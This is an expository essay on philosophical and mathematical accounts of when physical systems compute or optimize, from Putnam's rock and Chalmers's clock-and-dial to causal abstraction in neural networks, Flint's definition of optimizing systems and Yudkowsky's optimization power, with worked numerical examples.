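The argument that every SAT solver optimizes its surroundings relied on an isomorphism between an algorithm and the matter that runs it. If the standard for isomorphism is loose enough, an ordinary rock runs the solver too. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof of this in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right kind of program. If a rock runs every program, functionalism implies that rocks have minds.

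Putnam's proof concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. His example automaton alternates between two states, A and B. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the proof in detail.

Take a rock and the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. At each instant the rock has a maximal state, which is its physical condition in complete detail. Putnam assumes that the rock never returns to an earlier maximal state, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from outside keep altering it slightly. Let s1 be the set of maximal states that the rock goes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. These sets do not overlap. Now define two broader physical states:

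a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

If a stands for A and b for B, the states the rock goes through between 12:00 and 12:07 (a, b, a, b, a, b, a) match the automaton's sequence ABABABA. The procedure uses no special facts about rocks or this automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton.

In 1992, John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor, as the philosopher Oron Shagrir recounts. Searle reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them will match the program's structure. He gave no construction like Putnam's, but the wall became the more famous example.

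### How a rock can minimize any function

Putnam's method also makes the rock an optimizer_1. Suppose a search program looks for the whole number from 0 to 4 that makes (x − 4)² as small as possible. It starts at 0 and adds 1 as long as the score falls, so it goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then stays at 4. To make the rock run this search, let s1 stand for 0, s2 for 1, and so on. The brute-force SAT search from the previous section, which stops at 010, is just as easy to match:

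| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| SAT search | 000 | 001 | 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| Minimizing (x − 4)² | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximizing (x − 4)² | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this standard the rock minimizes and maximizes the same function during the same seven minutes. Moving from one row to another changes only the labels, not the rock. Everything would then be an optimizer_1, so nobody could use the term to infer anything about what an object does to its surroundings.

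The rock is also useless for solving the SAT problem. To read 010 off it at 12:02, a person would need to know which physical states belong to s3 and to have decided that s3 stands for 010, a decision that requires the answer to the problem.

Chalmers thinks Putnam's construction fails because it leaves out what the rock would have done if things had gone differently. Many people object instead that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers doesn't use this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. A real computer also groups enormous numbers of different physical conditions under a single label.

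### Counterfactuals, clocks and dials

According to Chalmers, an implementation has to support counterfactual conditionals. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for the automaton's state P, however it got there, it must move to a state that stands for whatever follows P. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways.

If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to none of the seven sets. Putnam tried to show that being in state a causes the rock to enter state b, but his proof uses the outside conditions during the following minute. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, because it is no surprise that the rock's state during that minute follows once all the influences on it are given.

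Also, the rock's states correspond only to states that the automaton visited. The SAT search would go from 110 to 111 if someone started it at 110, but no state of the rock stands for 110. Even if we picked one to stand for 110, we would have no reason to expect the rock's next state to stand for 111. According to Chalmers, the rock matches a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states in one run, but not the automaton's structure.

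He then shows that a slightly better rock can meet both demands. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Chalmers proves that any physical system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. The method works for the whole SAT search, including the starting points it didn't use, if the counter returns to 000 after 111:

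| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 | Dial at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 011 | 110 |
| 2 | 001 | 100 | 111 |
| 3 | 010 | 101 | 000 |
| 4 | 010 | 101 | 001 |
| 5 or more | 010 | 101 | 010 |

The table contains all eight assignments. From any cell, the next tick of the clock leads to the assignment that the solver would reach next, so every conditional holds. But the clock never checks a clause. The person who filled in the table did all the solving, and the clock would tick the same way for any other formula.

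Chalmers responds by requiring states with parts. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he holds that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, and he develops this for combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. The physical system needs a separate part for each component, with the right causal relations between the parts. In the SAT computer, the components include the bits a, b and c. A technician could change the circuit for a from 0 to 1 without changing the other two, so the state 000 would become 100 and the search would continue to 101. In the clock-and-dial system, no part holds a, and changing 000 to 100 means moving both the clock and the dial from 1 to 2.

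Chalmers concluded that implementation is not a vacuous relation and that criticisms like Searle's fail. Other philosophers were not fully persuaded. Curtis Brown argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without input still have trivial implementations, very similar to the ones they were supposed to exclude. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program.

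Bishop's claim may matter for theories of mind, if one thinks a mind depends only on what actually happens. It matters less for steering, because whether a machine steers its environment depends on what it would do after a perturbation, and a trace contains no information about that.

### A user who encodes and decodes

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) approaches the problem from engineering, where people regularly claim that unusual materials compute. According to the paper, such claims often arise when someone sets a stone or a soap bubble going, measures its initial and final states, and then picks a computation and a representation that connect the two. The soap bubble is then said to have solved a complex optimization problem. Because so many representations are available, almost any computation will fit.

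Their own account uses a commuting diagram, in which two routes lead to the same place. Let p be the initial state of a device, R the relation that gives its abstract representation, H the device's physical evolution, and C the abstract computation. One can represent p abstractly and then apply C, or let the device run and then represent the result. The diagram commutes if the two outcomes differ by less than some tolerance ε:

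|C(R(p)) − R(H(p))| < ε.

Their example is a computer that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. The user encodes the numbers as voltages in two registers, the hardware changes the voltages, and the user decodes the final voltages as 11. Working out the sum on paper also gives 11, so the diagram commutes. Once engineers trust that it will commute for sums they haven't tried, they can use the machine to predict the answer instead of working it out on paper. Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as this use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract evolution.

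A computer therefore needs a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, at least one basic physical operation, and diagrams that commute. It also needs a "computational entity" that does the encoding and decoding, such as a student using a calculator. The entity doesn't have to be human or conscious, and it could be another computer. But it must be capable of the encoding, so a cat that happens to type a program for solving a differential equation as it walks across a keyboard is not solving the equation.

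Putnam's rock does not count as running a program because he chose the representation after the fact. If people need the final state to decide which calculation a system ran, they have not used the system to predict anything. The same is true of the clock and dial, because nobody could label the cells without working through the search.

Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, object that Horsman and colleagues' account places no restrictions on the abstract representation, and so risks defining computing too broadly, as Putnam's does. Horsman and colleagues also hold that a device is not computing if the computational entity leaves before the decoding. On their view, if the only user of the SAT computer goes home for good during a run, the machine was never computing, even though its circuits switch and its fan blows just as they would have if the user had stayed. If they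 are right, we can't infer a machine's effects on the room from whether it counts as a computer, because that status can change while the effects stay the same.

### Mechanisms with the function of computing

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account excludes the rock without requiring a user. In his view, a physical computing system is a mechanism (a set of organized parts) whose function is to compute. "Function" here has roughly its biological sense, in which the function of a heart is to pump blood, although hearts also make a noise. A rock has no function of this kind, so it doesn't compute, whatever labels somebody attaches to its states.

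Piccinini also requires the mechanism to manipulate physical states according to a rule that depends on the differences between those states but not on what they are made of. A mechanism can follow the rule for binary addition using voltages, beads or cogwheels. A stomach has parts and a function, but digestion isn't computation, because it depends on the chemistry of the food.

The account fits the SAT computer well. Its function is to manipulate bits, and the heat is a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. But we can know a machine's function without knowing everything it does, and functions can depend on circumstances. If a gardener runs an old computer in a greenhouse only for its warmth, heating is arguably one of its functions.

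Dehghani (2026) argues in *Autonomous Physical Computation* that the mechanistic account rightly demands robust structure instead of arbitrary labels, but remains descriptive because it lacks a concrete connection to the dynamics of physical systems. A theory of causes can supply some of that connection, although Piccinini himself denies that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

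### Causal abstraction

Chalmers required the machine's causal structure to mirror the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this requirement precise by describing both the machine and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of certain others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by holding a variable at 1 regardless of the values of its causes.

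Let L be the low-level model of the machine and H the high-level model of the algorithm. Run(L) is the list of values that L's variables take when the model runs, and L_i is the model after an intervention i. The implementation map now has two parts. One part, τ, translates the machine's values into the algorithm's values. The other part, ω, translates interventions on the machine into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is

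τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω covers.

If someone interferes with the machine, lets it run and translates the result, they get the same answer as if they had made the corresponding change to the algorithm and then run it.

Their example is a task in which a person or an animal sees two pairs of objects. The pairs match if both contain identical objects or if both contain different ones. The algorithm is a circuit of XNOR gates, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4, and the rules are

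B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), C = XNOR(B1, B2).

With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first two differ and the last two match, so B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and C is 0. If someone forces B1 to 1, C becomes 1.

A small neural network can implement this circuit. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units each, and one output. The first two units in the first hidden layer hold max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), where x1 and x2 are the first two inputs. The map assigns B1 = 1 to this pair of units if their values are equal and B1 = 0 if they differ. Identical inputs leave both units at 0, which stands for B1 = 1. Inputs 1 and 0 produce the values 1 and 0, and inputs 0 and 1 produce 0 and 1, both of which stand for B1 = 0. The next two units stand for B2 in the same way, and an output of zero stands for C = 1.

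In one test of the condition, the network receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and its first two hidden units are forced to 0. Forcing those units to 0 corresponds to forcing B1 to 1 in the circuit. The network's output drops to 0, which stands for C = 1, as the condition requires. The four units in the second hidden layer take part in every run, but nothing in the circuit corresponds to them.

We can't run such a test on Putnam's rock. He matched the rock's states to the automaton's during a single undisturbed run, so his map doesn't determine which change to the rock would count as changing the automaton from B to A at 12:03.

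### A new triviality theorem

Networks that learn from examples are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other researchers trained one on the matching task, they couldn't find separate groups of units for B1 and B2. They did find the circuit after a rotation, which describes the same layer using new variables, each a mixture of the old ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a reversible change of variables a translation. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if translating the system and then grouping its variables produces that algorithm.

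Allowing translations raises the question of how complicated they may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on their complexity, any neural network maps perfectly onto any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Geiger and colleagues summarize these assumptions as requiring that the network give the right outputs for the task, be big enough for the algorithm to fit, and have roughly reversible steps between its layers. They regard the result as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it holds even when the mapping must respect causes and counterfactuals.

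Sutter and colleagues also tested powerful maps on language models. In one experiment, they used sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They replaced part of a model's internal state with the value it would have had for another sentence, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the model were running the algorithm. With complex enough maps, the match reached 100 percent, even in untrained models with random weights. Such maps also worked for very small trained models that could not do the task. These results suggest that the structure came from the map, much as the person who labelled the clock and dial had done the solving.

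This problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. In their data, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on.

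Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. Even a contorted map shows how, in principle, to control the network as if it were running the algorithm, and they think this is enough for a minimal notion of implementation. But a contorted map lacks explanatory value. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do it with arrows, once she can tell "up" from "down". A map that works only for the cases used to construct it doesn't support such a prediction. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for maps whose variables are native to the way the system works.

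On this reply, it is easy to show that a system implements an algorithm, but harder to show that the algorithm explains the system's behaviour. People who worry about what a machine will do in new circumstances need to show the latter. The theorem is less of a problem for a desktop computer, because its engineers chose the map before they built the machine, and that map also works for programs that nobody had written at the time.

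### Dynamics that respect the grouping

In July 2026, Dehghani proposed a condition that concerns the machine's dynamics directly. Let F take each physical state to the next one, and let G do the same for the abstract states. Let Π be a coarse-graining, a map that assigns physical states to abstract states and usually assigns many physical states to the same one. The machine implements G if

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

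for every physical state x in the relevant range. This is much the same condition as Wolpert and Korbel's, but Dehghani derives a useful test from it: if two physical states stand for the same abstract state, their successors must also stand for the same abstract state. When they don't, no abstract rule G exists for that grouping.

Real machines are noisy, so Dehghani also requires the groups to be further apart than the uncertainty in the physical state, and the transitions to succeed with high probability despite disturbances. A computer meets this requirement by keeping a wide gap between the voltages for 0 and 1. Putnam's rock does not meet it, because his construction does not cover states close to the ones the rock actually went through.

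The clock and dial also satisfy the condition that Dehghani presents as separating computing from arbitrary labelling. Every tick takes a cell of the table to the correct next cell, and a good clock resists noise. So the condition must be combined with something like Chalmers's structured states or Horsman's requirement of prediction.

Another criterion in Dehghani's paper, closure, does distinguish the two systems. A closed system contains a physical readout that selects which operation comes next. In the SAT computer, the result of checking the clauses determines whether the counter advances, while the clock ticks regardless. Dehghani's example of a system without closure is a droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid. The droplet's waves record where it has been and push it along, and shifting the timing of its bounces makes it retrace its path and erase the waves. But the experimenters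 trigger the shift, so the droplet doesn't select its own operations. Dehghani uses closure to test whether a system is autonomous, not whether it computes, and even a controller that flips back and forth forever can be closed.

### Details that the map leaves out

Dehghani's position has changed on whether physical and computational states must match one-to-one, as the word "isomorphism" implies. In 2023, Dehghani and Caterina defined physical computation by a pair of maps, one in each direction, that exactly undo each other. Taken literally, this would require someone who read 010 off a computer and then encoded 010 again to restore the exact temperature of the chip and the position of every electron. Dehghani and Caterina allowed for a looser relation between the maps, and by 2026 Dehghani explicitly replaced one-to-one matching with groups of physical states.

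A workable map must be many-to-one, as it was for MENACE, because a computer is only reliable if small physical differences don't change the result. People who call the relation an isomorphism are therefore using the word loosely. The relation is also asymmetric. Horsman (2018) points out in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* that any physical object can have an abstract description, but many abstract objects, such as a Turing machine with an infinite tape, have no physical counterpart.

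The details inside a group can still affect other things. Let e(x) be some effect that the machine has on its environment when it is in the physical state x. Knowing the algorithm's state is enough to work out this effect only if

Π(x) = Π(x′) implies e(x) = e(x′).

A lamp wired to bit b of the SAT computer meets this condition, since it is on whenever b is 1. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the wiring can predict when it will light up. Interference with a radio in the next room doesn't meet the condition, because two computers may both hold 010 and run the same search correctly while one has a metal case that blocks its stray field and the other has a plastic case that doesn't.

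Details of this kind can also disturb the computation. The map groups a cool chip holding 010 with a hot chip holding 010. At ordinary temperatures this is harmless, because both chips stay at 010. If the hot chip gets so hot that its circuits fail, it may go to 110 instead, and the grouping no longer satisfies Dehghani's condition. An engineer can find this limit by testing the chip at different temperatures, but not by studying the algorithm, which has no variable for temperature.

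## A program that computes the square root of two

If a machine is steering something, it should carry on after a disturbance. Alex Flint built a definition of optimization on this idea, and his first example in *The ground of optimization* is a few lines of Python code that find the square root of two. The code minimizes the objective function

y = (x² − 2)²,

which is zero when x is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else.

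The method is gradient descent. The program keeps its current estimate in one variable, calculates the slope of the objective function there, moves the estimate a little way downhill, and repeats. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 the next estimate is

x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) = 1.4x − 0.2x³.

Starting from 1.0, the estimate goes to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, and a few steps later it agrees with √2 to five decimal places.

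A programmer with a debugger can overwrite the estimate while the loop is running. Flint points out that the following steps then push it back towards √2, and that this is unusual for software. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using would probably crash the server or corrupt its output. The table shows what the square root program does after various values replace the estimate in the middle of a run:

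| New value | Next three estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
| 3.0 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 3.4 | −3.101, 1.622, 1.417 | √2 |
| 5.0 | −18, 1,141, −297 million | nowhere |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Flint's claim that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever" is wrong. At 3.0 the slope is so steep that the first step carries the estimate past √2 and zero to −1.2, and it then settles at −√2. At 5.0 each step overshoots by more than the last, until the numbers are too large for Python to handle and the program crashes. The same growth happens from any starting value above 2√3, or about 3.464. At exactly 2√3, the estimate would jump between 2√3 and −2√3 forever. An initial estimate of zero never moves, because zero is the top of a hump between the two roots and the slope there is zero.

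Flint's code uses a much smaller step size, 0.001, which moves the dividing line out to about 22.4. But it also stops as soon as the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, which happens immediately for any starting estimate within about a billionth of zero. The numbers a standard 64-bit variable can hold are crowded near zero, and only about one in sixty of them is neither too small nor too large for the program to find a root.

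### The definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. When something pushes the system out of its basin, Flint says that it "dies". The estimate of 5.0 is outside the basin.

The basin depends on the target. With a step size of 0.05 and √2 as the only target, the basin contains every number between 0 and √7 (about 2.646) and some separate bands further out, one of which contains 3.4, but it doesn't contain 3.0. If the target set contains both roots, the basin at that step size is almost everything between −3.464 and 3.464, including 3.0. Flint's definition allows for several targets, as with a ball in a valley that has more than one low point. His claim about the program is therefore easy to repair by counting both roots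 as targets, but then disturbed runs don't all end with the same answer.

So far, the configurations have been numbers. Flint insists on physical configurations, meaning arrangements of the atoms that make up the computer, because he wants the analysis to always cover a complete system. The target set then contains every arrangement in which the memory cells for the estimate hold the right answer, or the closest number the computer can store. The basin contains the arrangements in which a working computer is running the program. A number line shows the estimate but leaves out the processor that changes it by following the code. It therefore can't represent a processor failure or a power cut.

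Like φ(y) in Wolpert and Korbel's condition for emulation, this target set contains all the physical states that stand for one state of an algorithm. Flint's physical description therefore still relies on an implementation map to determine which arrangements of atoms count as holding √2.

The run from 5.0 shows that a working computer running the right code can still fail. In this physical analysis, Flint assumes that the objective function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and says that the algorithm will then certainly reach the minimum. But (x² − 2)² is not convex, because it has a hump at zero, and convexity wouldn't guarantee success anyway. For example, x⁴ is convex, but gradient descent starting from 4 with a step size of 0.05 jumps to −8.8 and then diverges.

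### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ. The first is robustness, meaning how many dimensions of a system someone can disturb, and how far, without changing where it is heading. The square root program is robust along one dimension, the value of the estimate, and only while the loop is running. If someone overwrites the answer after the program stops, the program won't correct it.

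Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The computer running the program divides fairly cleanly, since the processor and code optimize the estimate. Flint notes that highly dualistic systems may tolerate changes to the part being optimized but break easily when someone changes the part doing the optimizing. Here, the program soon corrects a wrong estimate, but an error in its instructions may stop it.

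A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing the 2 inside the brackets of the slope formula to a 3 makes the program find √3 instead. In binary, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11, so the change flips a single bit.

Flint's other examples differ from the computer in these respects. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever someone puts it, and no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else, but it would not roll there if it were a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but also more fragile, because one flipped bit might disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the top. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree.

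A tree grows towards its full size from a seed, or after losing a branch or even its whole trunk. Flint denies that any part of the tree is the engine. Even DNA, the obvious candidate, does nothing without the rest of the cell, and changing the shape of the leaves would mean changing the DNA in all the tree's cells at once.

He uses a billiard table and a satellite as examples of systems that are not optimizing. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

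Both verdicts depend on the choice of target. One reader observed that thin air and the pressure of sunlight gradually slow a satellite, so it behaves like the ball in the valley if the target is "scrap on the surface of the Earth". If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, the target can be its original orbit. The billiard table also has a target if the configurations include the balls' speeds as well as their positions. Friction brings the balls to rest however hard someone hits them, and the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of the possible states. Flint says that the table has no robust dimensions, which is true of the balls' positions but not of their speeds.

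### A solver that does not iterate

Flint's longest reply was to an objection about solvers that reach the answer in one pass. Such a program could set the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero, solve by algebra to get 0, √2 and −√2, compare their scores of 4, 0 and 0, and output √2. It solves the same optimization problem, but no estimate moves gradually towards the answer. The reader who raised the objection thought a definition of optimization shouldn't need a notion of time, since the mathematical problem of finding a minimum has none.

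Flint agreed that people ordinarily call such methods optimization and that his definition doesn't match this usage. He is interested in processes that drive the state of the world towards a target and keep doing so when something interferes, which he thinks are central to AI and agency. He compared two methods from linear algebra. Gaussian elimination solves a set of equations in a fixed sequence of steps, so if a bit flips partway through, later steps make the resulting error worse. The usual methods for a singular value decomposition (a way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts) are iterative, and Flint said they would drive the error back to zero.

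An iterative method corrects errors only if it keeps the original problem and uses it in every round, as the square root program uses the number 2. Many standard programs for singular value decomposition are also iterative, but they overwrite the matrix as they go, so if a bit flips in the working copy, they compute the decomposition of a slightly different matrix.

Flint also remarked that one-pass methods are rare in practice and often have an iterative calculation at their core. For example, the quadratic formula gives 3 + √2 as one solution of x² − 6x + 7 = 0, and a computer will typically find √2 by iteration. The objector replied that the iteration then solves only a subproblem. If someone overwrites the estimate of √2 during the calculation, the program corrects it, but if someone overwrites the 3, the final answer is wrong. The objector thought that much reasoning has this structure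 and that an AI system could have it too, in which case making the parts pursue the right targets might not be enough to make the whole system do so.

Another reader described a program that improves its answer gradually but that the definition excludes. It runs thousands of identical copies of a hill-climbing search, which works like gradient descent but maximizes instead of minimizing, and it halts if any copy differs from the others. If nothing disturbs it, the program always reaches the top of a hill. But the definition requires a system to reach its target despite perturbations, and almost any perturbation makes this program halt. The reader worried that people might rely on the definition to detect optimizers that form inside AI systems, and would miss one built like this.

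### Programs that pass too easily

The definition also covers programs that don't solve a problem. One of Flint's readers suggested a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. Its target configuration has the variable at 0, its basin contains every other value, and it undoes any change within one step. It is more robust than the square root program because it recovers from any value, including 5.0.

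Someone in the debate about one-pass solvers defended the algebraic solver along the same lines. They argued that the memory cells for the output can hold anything at the start and hold the right answer at the end, so the system has moved from a large set of configurations to a small one. The objector replied that this argument would apply to every deterministic program with an output. Flint's emphasis on perturbations helps a little, because the algebraic solver does not correct a change made after it has written its answer, but the program that keeps writing 0 still meets the definition.

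The square root program uses gradient descent, adjusting its estimate according to how far x² is from 2, whereas the program that writes 0 compares nothing and has its answer written in its code. Flint's definition ignores this difference because it concerns only where a system goes. The program that writes 0 is therefore an optimizing system in his sense but not an optimizer_1 in Skalse's, while the algebraic solver is an optimizer_1 but not an optimizing system unless the standard is very low.

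Writing 0 counts as extremely strong optimization, rather than very weak, under one measure suggested in the discussion, which compares the size of the target set with the size of the basin. The program takes a 64-bit variable from any of its 2⁶⁴ possible states to just one.

The same reader used dummy variables to show a further weakness in the comparison. Suppose a programmer adds ten bits that play no part in finding the square root, and the program resets them all to 0 at every step. The basin is now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large but the target set is the same size, so the program appears to be a much more powerful optimizer. The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the configuration space, but doubted that two observers would always get similar measurements.

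Flint's insistence on physical configurations partly answers this, because imagining extra bits doesn't enlarge a real computer's basin. But a real computer has plenty of memory that its operating system routinely clears, and somebody has to decide whether to include it. Even for a single variable, the basin's size depends on how we measure it. The square root program's basin contains about one in sixty of the values that the variable can hold, but its length on the number line is a negligible fraction of the range, because the largest of those values is about 10³⁰⁸.

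Flint's requirement that the target be smaller than the basin also excludes some systems that people might want to count as optimizers. A reader imagined a capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which doesn't try to restore the position once someone disturbs the pieces. Its target and its basin are the same set, so it isn't an optimizing system under Flint's definition, even if it is very good at protecting the position.

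### Heat and entropy

A commenter raised a different objection, that no closed physical system fits the definition because entropy tends to increase. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see. When entropy grows, the system spreads into a larger set of arrangements, but Flint's definition requires the system to move into a smaller one.

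In the square root program, the estimates 1.0 and 2.0 both lead to 1.2, so after one step you can't tell from the variable which one it started with. But the basic laws of physics don't merge two different states of a closed system into one. The difference has to survive somewhere, and in a computer it ends up in the heat that the circuits give off. As the memory cells move into a smaller set of states, the atoms of the whole machine and the air around it spread into a larger one.

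The commenter's own example was a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed container of soil and air. The commenter argued that there are vastly more microscopic arrangements with the mushroom than without it because the growth gives off heat, even though a fully grown mushroom looks like a more special arrangement than soil.

*The ground of optimization* discusses the related problem that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint didn't consider this very serious, since engineers say a thermostat keeps a house warm without mentioning that both will eventually decay. As possible refinements, he suggested assuming an external power source or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T. The time limit doesn't answer the commenter's point, which applies from the first step. The external power source does, if the outside world also provides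 somewhere for the entropy to go, as another participant proposed. A system that narrows down its possibilities by some number of bits would then have to export at least that many bits of entropy.

This is a reasonable repair, but it changes the definition, because Flint introduced an optimizing system as physically closed, and a computer with a power supply and a fan is open. The commenter also considered describing configurations more coarsely, so that a mushroom counts as more special than soil, but saw no rigorous way to do it.

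The choice of description can also reverse the verdict on whether a system is an optimizer. A metal bar left alone reaches an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold, so counted by temperature patterns, it has a single target and an enormous basin. Counted by arrangements of atoms, nearly all the bar's possible states already have an even temperature, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Flint uses this kind of reasoning to deny that the universe as a whole is an optimizing system, or to call it an extremely weak one. If he counted temperature patterns, as people usually do for metal bars, he would have to say the opposite.

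### Is it just an attractor?

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting conditions. Flint says that his optimizing systems are very close to systems with attractors. A reviewer of the essay went further and argued that Flint's definition is the standard definition of a system with an attractor plus a redundant clause about perturbations, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target.

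The table of overwritten estimates supports the reviewer. The program keeps no record of earlier estimates, so a perturbation only gives it a new starting point. Changing the estimate to 3.0 halfway through a run, for example, has the same effect as starting from 3.0. The clause about perturbations is still useful for examining a system whose basin people don't know, because they can interfere with the system and see what happens.

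Flint sometimes uses the mathematics loosely. He gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which is a loop that attracts nearby paths, but elsewhere in the essay he classifies the satellite as a system that doesn't optimize. The second classification is right for an ideal orbit, because a nudged satellite doesn't return to its original path.

An old idea can still be right, and the reviewer encouraged using dynamical systems theory to study AI. The more serious complaint was that attractors leave out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to include bacteria spreading an infection and a runaway greenhouse effect, which call for very different solutions. Flint does distinguish optimizing systems from goal-directed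 agents, using the tree as an example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent, but the reviewer complained that he doesn't explain the difference.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists "attractors as boring optimization" among its difficult cases. The square root program is arguably one of these boring cases. The only interesting step is choosing a function whose minimum is at the square root of two. After that, the program only has to adjust its estimate to reduce the function's value.

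### A target inside the machine

With its basin corrected, the computer running the square root program is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Its target set restricts only the contents of a few memory cells. If the boundary goes around the whole computer, those cells are inside the system, as with the carpenter's solver, so the program's success is no evidence that the computer steers anything in its environment.

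Flint's definition can't supply that evidence by itself, because it applies to a whole system without dividing it into an optimizer and an environment. He thinks the question "is X an optimizer?" often has no answer and prefers to ask whether the overall system is an optimizing system. Skalse's optimizer_2, however, requires the division. A commenter in a related discussion suggested connecting the two ideas by drawing a boundary and then checking whether the target set constrains anything outside it.

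Suppose an engineer adds a lever on the wall and a motor that can raise or lower it. In one version, the program computes √2 in memory as before, and the motor then sets the lever to that height in centimetres. If someone then pushes the lever up to 2 centimetres, it stays there, because the program doesn't depend on the lever's position.

In another version, the lever replaces the variable. A sensor reads its height, the program calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² at that height, and the motor moves the lever by one step. The engineer also removes the instruction that ends the loop. Starting at 1 centimetre, the lever moves to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393. If someone pushes it up to 2 centimetres, it drops to 1.2 and climbs towards 1.414 again. The program performs the same gradient descent as before, but its target is now a height of the lever on the wall.

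## A bottle cap, a liver and a network that plays Sokoban

If nobody touches the lever, both versions of the engineer's machine leave it at about 1.414 centimetres. An observer can tell them apart by pushing the lever and watching what happens, or by opening the machine and reading the program. Similarly, some definitions of an optimizer are based on a system's effects on the world, and others on the internal process that produces them.

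### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of effects in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if no optimizer is at work. Let p be the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that actually happened. The optimization power, in bits, is then

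−log₂ p.

If all outcomes are equally likely, p is the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Each halving of p adds one bit. The SAT solver's answer, 010, also scores 2 bits, because two of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

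The ranking also avoids the problem that waste heat caused for Flint's definition. Yudkowsky imagines forcing a switch to 1, whether it starts at 0 or 1. If the ranking covers only the switch, the heat this releases doesn't count against the result.

Suppose a bottle contains ten molecules of water, and without a cap each molecule would be equally likely to be inside or outside an hour later. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and only one has all ten molecules inside. If a cap keeps them all in, the cap's optimization power is −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If one molecule gets out, 11 arrangements are at least as good as the result, and the optimization power falls to about 6.5 bits.

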